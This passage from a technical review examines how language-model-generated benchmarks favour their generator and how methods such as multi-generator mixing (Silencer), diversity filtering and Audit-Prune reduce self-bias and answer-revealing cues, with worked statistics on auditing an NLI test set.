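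The statistical model did not test whether GPT-based systems did especially well on queries that GPT-4 had written, and the evidence for this comes from plots based on only 18 queries. *SynDL* (2024), a larger generated collection, reports that GPT-based systems did not rank higher with GPT-4's labels, but this result concerns the labels more than the wording of the queries.

Agreement also varies with the language. In *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied searches by people who remember details of a film or person but not the name. GPT-4o wrote queries from summaries of Wikipedia pages, and the researchers compared how 27 search systems ranked on these queries and on real ones in each of three languages. Agreement was strong in Chinese and Korean and lower in Japanese.

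English instructions to GPT-4o worked better for Japanese, while the language of the instructions mattered little for Korean. He and colleagues chose the best prompt for each language using the same real queries they used to measure agreement, so the results for the chosen prompts are probably somewhat optimistic. They also filled gaps in the real queries with machine translations from English.

### Ranking settings and ranking models

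The same generated questions can be useful for one decision and misleading for another. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that search a set of documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. For each of four document collections, the researchers compared 100 questions with answers written by GPT-4o to 94 to 100 human-written questions.

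In the first experiment, the researchers varied how much text the search step returned and kept the language model the same. Results on the generated and human-written questions mostly agreed on which of four settings was best. Kendall's tau averaged 0.84 when BLEU, a measure of word overlap, scored the answers, and 0.67 on two other measures of similarity to the reference answer, but only 0.08 on one measure of the search step. A single passage was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not enough for a human-written one, so results on the generated questions did not show the harm of retrieving too little.

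The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The two sets of questions often ranked the models differently, and some correlations were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's questions were simpler and more specific than the human-written ones, which could affect models differently depending on their answering style. They also suggest that the questions may have favoured GPT-4o's style, but they did not test this with a second generator.

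With only four or five systems in each ranking, one reversed pair lowers tau by 0.33 (four systems) or 0.20 (five). The settings in the first experiment may also have been easier to rank, because more retrieved text generally helped on both versions. In the second experiment, a model could score higher because of the wording, the simpler questions or the style of the reference answers. The two versions also ranked models differently on measures that do not use the reference answers, so those answers cannot be the whole explanation.

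## Tested ways to reduce the generator's influence on an evaluation set

The easiest remedy is to tell the generator which cues to avoid. This worked well in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's small test, but it only helps with cues the builder already knows about. The other remedies researchers have measured are splitting the writing among several models and discarding some of what a model writes.

### Sharing the work among several generators

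Yuan and colleagues designed a method called Silencer for tests with answer keys. Several models each write a test, and Silencer changes the process in four places:

1. Each generator lists the ways in which questions could vary, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. Every generator then merges all the lists and writes its questions from the merged version.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
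3. All the generators answer the question. The one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then sets the final label.
4. The finished test draws questions from every generator, with more from those whose tests agree best with the pooled results.

The shares in the last step come from a loop that needs no human-written data. Every generator starts with an equal share. The loop averages each model's scores over all the tests, using the current shares as weights, and then updates the shares:

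new share of a generator ∝ max(0, correlation between scores on its test and the pooled scores) + 0.000001

It repeats this until the shares stabilize. Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting each test by the inverse of its generator's apparent self-bias, but those weights tracked true self-bias less closely.

They tested Silencer with two ways of generating questions. On average, it cut self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. The table shows what each step contributed with the better way of generating questions, averaged over mathematics, language understanding and common sense:

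| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.104 | 0.705 |
| Merged topics only | 0.100 | 0.712 |
| Rewording only | 0.098 | 0.710 |
| Label correction only | 0.090 | 0.731 |
| All three | 0.082 | 0.738 |
| All three, generators mixed equally | 0.016 | 0.833 |
| All three, weighted mix | 0.007 | 0.863 |

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing. The three changes to individual questions together removed only about a fifth of the self-bias. However, no version mixed the unchanged questions, so the study does not show how much mixing alone would reduce self-bias.

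Part of the fall in self-bias is dilution. If seven generators contribute equally, each has written a seventh of the test, so an advantage of 0.10 on its own questions adds about 0.014 to its overall result. The higher correlation with the human-written benchmark is better evidence that the test improved, but the strength of that evidence depends on the benchmark's quality. For common sense, the benchmark was HellaSwag, where a model can choose most of the correct answers from the options alone.

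With three generators, self-bias was 0.031 for an equal mix and 0.030 for a weighted one, so the weighting made almost no difference. With seven generators, self-bias was 0.008 for the equal mix and 0.005 for the weighted one. Making the test four times as long left self-bias unchanged in an equal mix. Silencer uses about 30% more tokens than the basic method, and the builder needs access to several good models.

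Xu and colleagues warn that a model used to reword questions may add its own biases. Rewording a whole test with one other model may just replace the generator's biases with that model's. Silencer limits this risk by picking a rewriter at random for each question. Rewording alone also had little benefit, lowering self-bias from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics but leaving it at 0.11 in common sense.

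Mixing tests from several generators can't remove habits that the generators share. If all of them write "sleeping" into contradictions, the mixed test will contain just as many of those cues. Weighting each test by its agreement with the pooled results could even make a shared bias worse. If six of seven generators had the same bias, the seventh generator's unbiased test would agree least and get the smallest share of the mix. Five of the seven generators in the study came from the GPT and Qwen families, so they probably had some habits in common.

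Models from different companies also share some preferences when they answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the answer options from a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the questions. Ten of 12 models chose the same option as Claude Haiku 4.5 between 42% and 53% of the time. Independent choices would have matched 25% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the models' shared knowledge of the law, and Ovcharov did not test whether the models also write alike.

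### Keeping the least repetitive texts

A builder with one generator can ask for more text than the test needs and keep the most varied part. Xu and colleagues tried this with their translation benchmarks in Bemba and Aymara. Each model wrote 200 texts, and the researchers kept the 50 that overlapped least with the model's other texts. For comparison, they also selected the 50 most similar texts and 50 at random. MetricX-QE graded the translations, and negative values again mean an advantage for the model that wrote the texts:

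| Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

Claude's self-bias changed the most, from −0.205 for the most similar texts to 0.045 for the least similar, although the paper calls its reduction more modest than the other models'. Random selection is a more realistic baseline than the most similar texts, because it is roughly what a builder gets without filtering. Compared with random selection, the filter removed just under a fifth of the self-bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1, while Claude went from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage of about the same size.

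Filtering the texts doesn't address a grader's preference for its own translations. When the models also graded the translations, the filter still moved Gemini's self-bias closer to zero, from −0.342 on random texts to −0.250 on the least similar ones, but it made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

The main expense is generating four times as much text, which costs little with a language model. The filter may also favour unusual texts, so a builder should check afterwards that the subjects and difficulty are still right. In a test with labels, the filter would probably catch many of GPT-4's contradictions about swimming in a pool, but its selection doesn't depend on the labels, which a varied set of items could still reveal.

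### Removing items that reveal their answers

Pruning methods target leaks by training a classifier on part of each item and removing the items that help it most. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues developed Audit-Prune and applied it to TruthfulQA, a human-written test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The current version of TruthfulQA has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer.

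A classifier given only the answers, without the questions, correctly labeled 68.9% of them as true or false, where chance is 50%. It used six features of each answer: the number of negation words, whether the answer starts with a negation, the amount of hedging, the length, the average word length and the variety of words. Negation mattered most. For example, the word "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones.

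Audit-Prune works as follows:

1. Train the classifier and score each pair of answers by how strongly it reinforces the pattern that the classifier uses.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score and train the classifier again.
3. Repeat until the classifier's AUC falls to a chosen limit, here 0.53. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.
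4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that do not push the AUC above the limit.

The score for a pair is:

score = Σ (weight of the feature in the classifier × gap between the two answers on that feature)

The score uses the absolute values of both quantities and sums only the features on which the pair's gap has the same sign as the dataset's average gap. For example, true answers contain more negations on average, so a pair with two negations in the true answer and none in the false answer gets a high score, while a pair with the opposite pattern gets nothing for that feature.

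The method kept 476 of the 790 questions, and the classifier's accuracy on those 476 was 52.2%. Retraining the classifier after each removal was essential. When the researchers scored the pairs only once and removed them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

Pruning removed two-fifths of the test, and some subjects lost far more than others. Only 1 of 10 questions about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions remained, compared with all 6 about misinformation. Many of the removed questions were probably sound, since the right answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Pruning affected rankings only a little. The order of 14 models on the remaining questions had a correlation of 0.915 with their order on the full test, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

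The method kept removing questions until that classifier failed, so the 52.2% is not independent evidence of success. A better check used 131 new questions in which a language model had reversed the cues, putting the negations and hedges in the false answers. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% of these right after training on the full TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the pruned version. Pruning had weakened the cues, but the classifier still did slightly worse than guessing.

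Generated tests can leak much more. HaluEval QA, a generated set, was the worst of the 14 benchmarks that Namjoo and colleagues audited. Its false answers averaged 11.2 words and its true answers 2.3, and the classifier's AUC was 0.973. Pruning would probably leave very little of such a set, so rewriting the answers at matching lengths would make more sense.

An older pruning method, AFLite (2020), does not need hand-picked features. It uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the items they most often predict correctly, and repeats. When Namjoo and colleagues used it to cut TruthfulQA to 476 questions, their six-feature classifier still scored 58.1%. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it pruned with the same six features that the classifier uses.

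Removing items changes scores even if the choice is arbitrary, so the right control is to remove the same number at random. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) included this control in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* when they filtered VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos. One model trained on similar questions scored 57.1 with the video and 44.7 without it, a gap of 12.4 points. Filters hand-written by people who had studied the test removed 54% of the questions and widened the gap to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4 on average. An automatic method related to AFLite widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

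### Side effects of filtering with a language model

Filtering with a language model can make a test unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite on SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense tests, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking on the test it had filtered, and none rose.

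Rankings of the other models also depended on the choice of filter. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model. With scores so close to chance, a few items could change the order. The stronger filters left a larger share of items on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the remaining difficulty may come from ambiguous or wrong labels.

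Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains the penalty when a panel of models votes on which items to keep. Suppose a test keeps only the items that fewer than half of the panel solve. A model's vote matters only when the other votes leave an item on the borderline. The test then drops the item if the model solves it and keeps it if the model fails. The model's vote can therefore never raise its own score, as long as the scored answers are the same ones that counted as votes.

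On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, Li estimates that being on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by 4.07 points, while being on a panel of 96 lowered it by 0.39. Panel members also lost 1.24 points when the models answered the same tasks in a different prompt format, even though those answers had not been used in the panel's vote. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family scored about 0.66 points lower, relative to unrelated models of similar ability, than they did with a more varied panel.

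When a builder filters a test with the model that wrote it, the writing tends to raise that model's score and the filtering tends to lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

Filtering out items that one model can answer without the questions may also leave many that a better model can. Ovcharov showed Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for 11,990 exam items, in eight random orders, and removed every item that Haiku answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, also without the questions.

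Changing the format of the options can work better. The options in that exam are complete legal statements, which a model can judge without seeing the question. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law questions, the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. Without the questions, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on LEXam, about the same as guessing. This change can't be made in NLI, where the hypothesis has to be a sentence.

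### A worked audit of 1,500 items

Suppose one model has written 1,500 NLI items, 500 for each label, and the builder has no other items from it. The builder can still train a hypothesis-only classifier by cross-validation, as Brown and colleagues recommend. The builder splits the items into five parts, trains on four, predicts the labels of the fifth, and repeats until every item has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. Hypotheses written for the same premise should stay in the same part.

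Say that the classifier gets 60% right. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,500) = 0.025

To interpret the 60%, assume that the classifier can answer a share s of the items from cues and guesses the rest among three labels:

0.60 = s + (1 − s) / 3, so s = (0.60 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.40

About 40% of the items can be answered without the premise (36% to 44% given the margin of error). The classifier scored as if it had answered 600 items from cues and guessed the other 900, getting 300 of those right by luck. Real cues often make a label more likely without determining it, so the 40% is a summary and doesn't identify 600 particular items.

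With BERT's accuracies from Proebsting and Poliak's study, the same formula gives 58% for SNLI and 94% for GPT-4's version. But their classifiers trained on more than 130,000 items, while this one trains on 1,200 at a time. A larger training set would probably reveal more.

The builder then trains another hypothesis-only classifier on human-written data, such as SNLI, and runs it on the same 1,500 items. Anything below about 36% is within the margin of error of guessing. These are four possible outcomes:

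| Trained on the generated items | Trained on human-written items | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | People leave most of the same cues | Change the instructions or the task, since a new generator may not help |
| 60% | 35% | The cues come from this generator, its prompt or the subject matter | Compare with another generator, or mix several |
| 35% | 50% | There are cues, but 1,200 items are too few to learn them from | Generate more items for training |
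| 35% | 35% | Neither classifier found any cues | Repeat with a stronger classifier |

Results can also fall in between. If the classifier trained on human-written data scored 45%, it would have 44% of the other classifier's above-chance accuracy (11.7 of 26.7 points). The builder should compare the two sets of predictions item by item, because classifiers with similar accuracy may use different cues.

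A low score from the classifier trained on human-written data is ambiguous when that data and the test cover different subjects. A classifier trained on photo captions may fail on sentences about contracts because its training data lacked the vocabulary. If it does well on human-written items about contracts but badly on generated ones, the generator's cues probably differ from those in the human-written data. Even if both classifiers score low, the test may still contain cues that depend on both sentences, which neither classifier would detect.

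If the builder uses a large language model as the classifier, the model's score may reflect what it already knows rather than patterns in the test. Brown and colleagues separate the two by measuring a text-only model before and after training it on the other parts of the test. On VSI-Bench, its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge with images, its score changed little, from 34.2 to 33.6. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, probably mostly from what it already knew.

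Before removing any items, the builder should score the evaluated models separately on the 900 items that the first classifier got right and the 600 that it got wrong. If the models rank in the same order on both, the cues may not be affecting the ranking much. For a model that scores 80%, cutting the test to 900 items would widen the margin of error from 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. It could also leave the labels unbalanced.

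### What to report with a single generator

A builder who can use only one generator can't measure its influence by comparing it with others. Publishing the following would let readers judge the risk for themselves:

- The exact version of the generator, because writing habits change between versions. The report should also name any models that labelled, reworded or filtered the items. For filtered benchmarks, Li recommends stating the voting rule and releasing each model's result on every item.
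- The full prompt, including its examples, since their wording can end up in the items. It also helps to say how many items the builder discarded and why.
- The accuracy of both partial-input classifiers, with the majority-class baseline and the number of training items. For multiple-choice tests, Ovcharov recommends correcting for position habits. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, which looks like a leak, but it chose option A 92% of the time and A was correct for 29% of the items.
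- The ranking with the generator's family left out, and that family's scores listed separately. Models from other companies may belong in this group if they trained on the generator's output. Ovcharov goes further and advises against using a model to write wrong options if the test will evaluate its family. The evidence for that is thin: without the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.1% on 113 items with wrong options that it had written and 27.4% on the human-written originals, a difference that could be due to chance.
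- The same models' scores on a human-written comparison set, with the same subject matter and instructions.

The comparison set has to be fairly large. With 300 human-written items and 1,500 generated ones, the difference between a model's two scores has a margin of error of about 5 points if it scores around 80% on both. If the reference models also averaged 80%, the average self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured would equal about 8.2 points in mathematics and 4.6 in language understanding. A set of that size would probably be enough to detect the mathematics bias but could easily miss the language understanding one.
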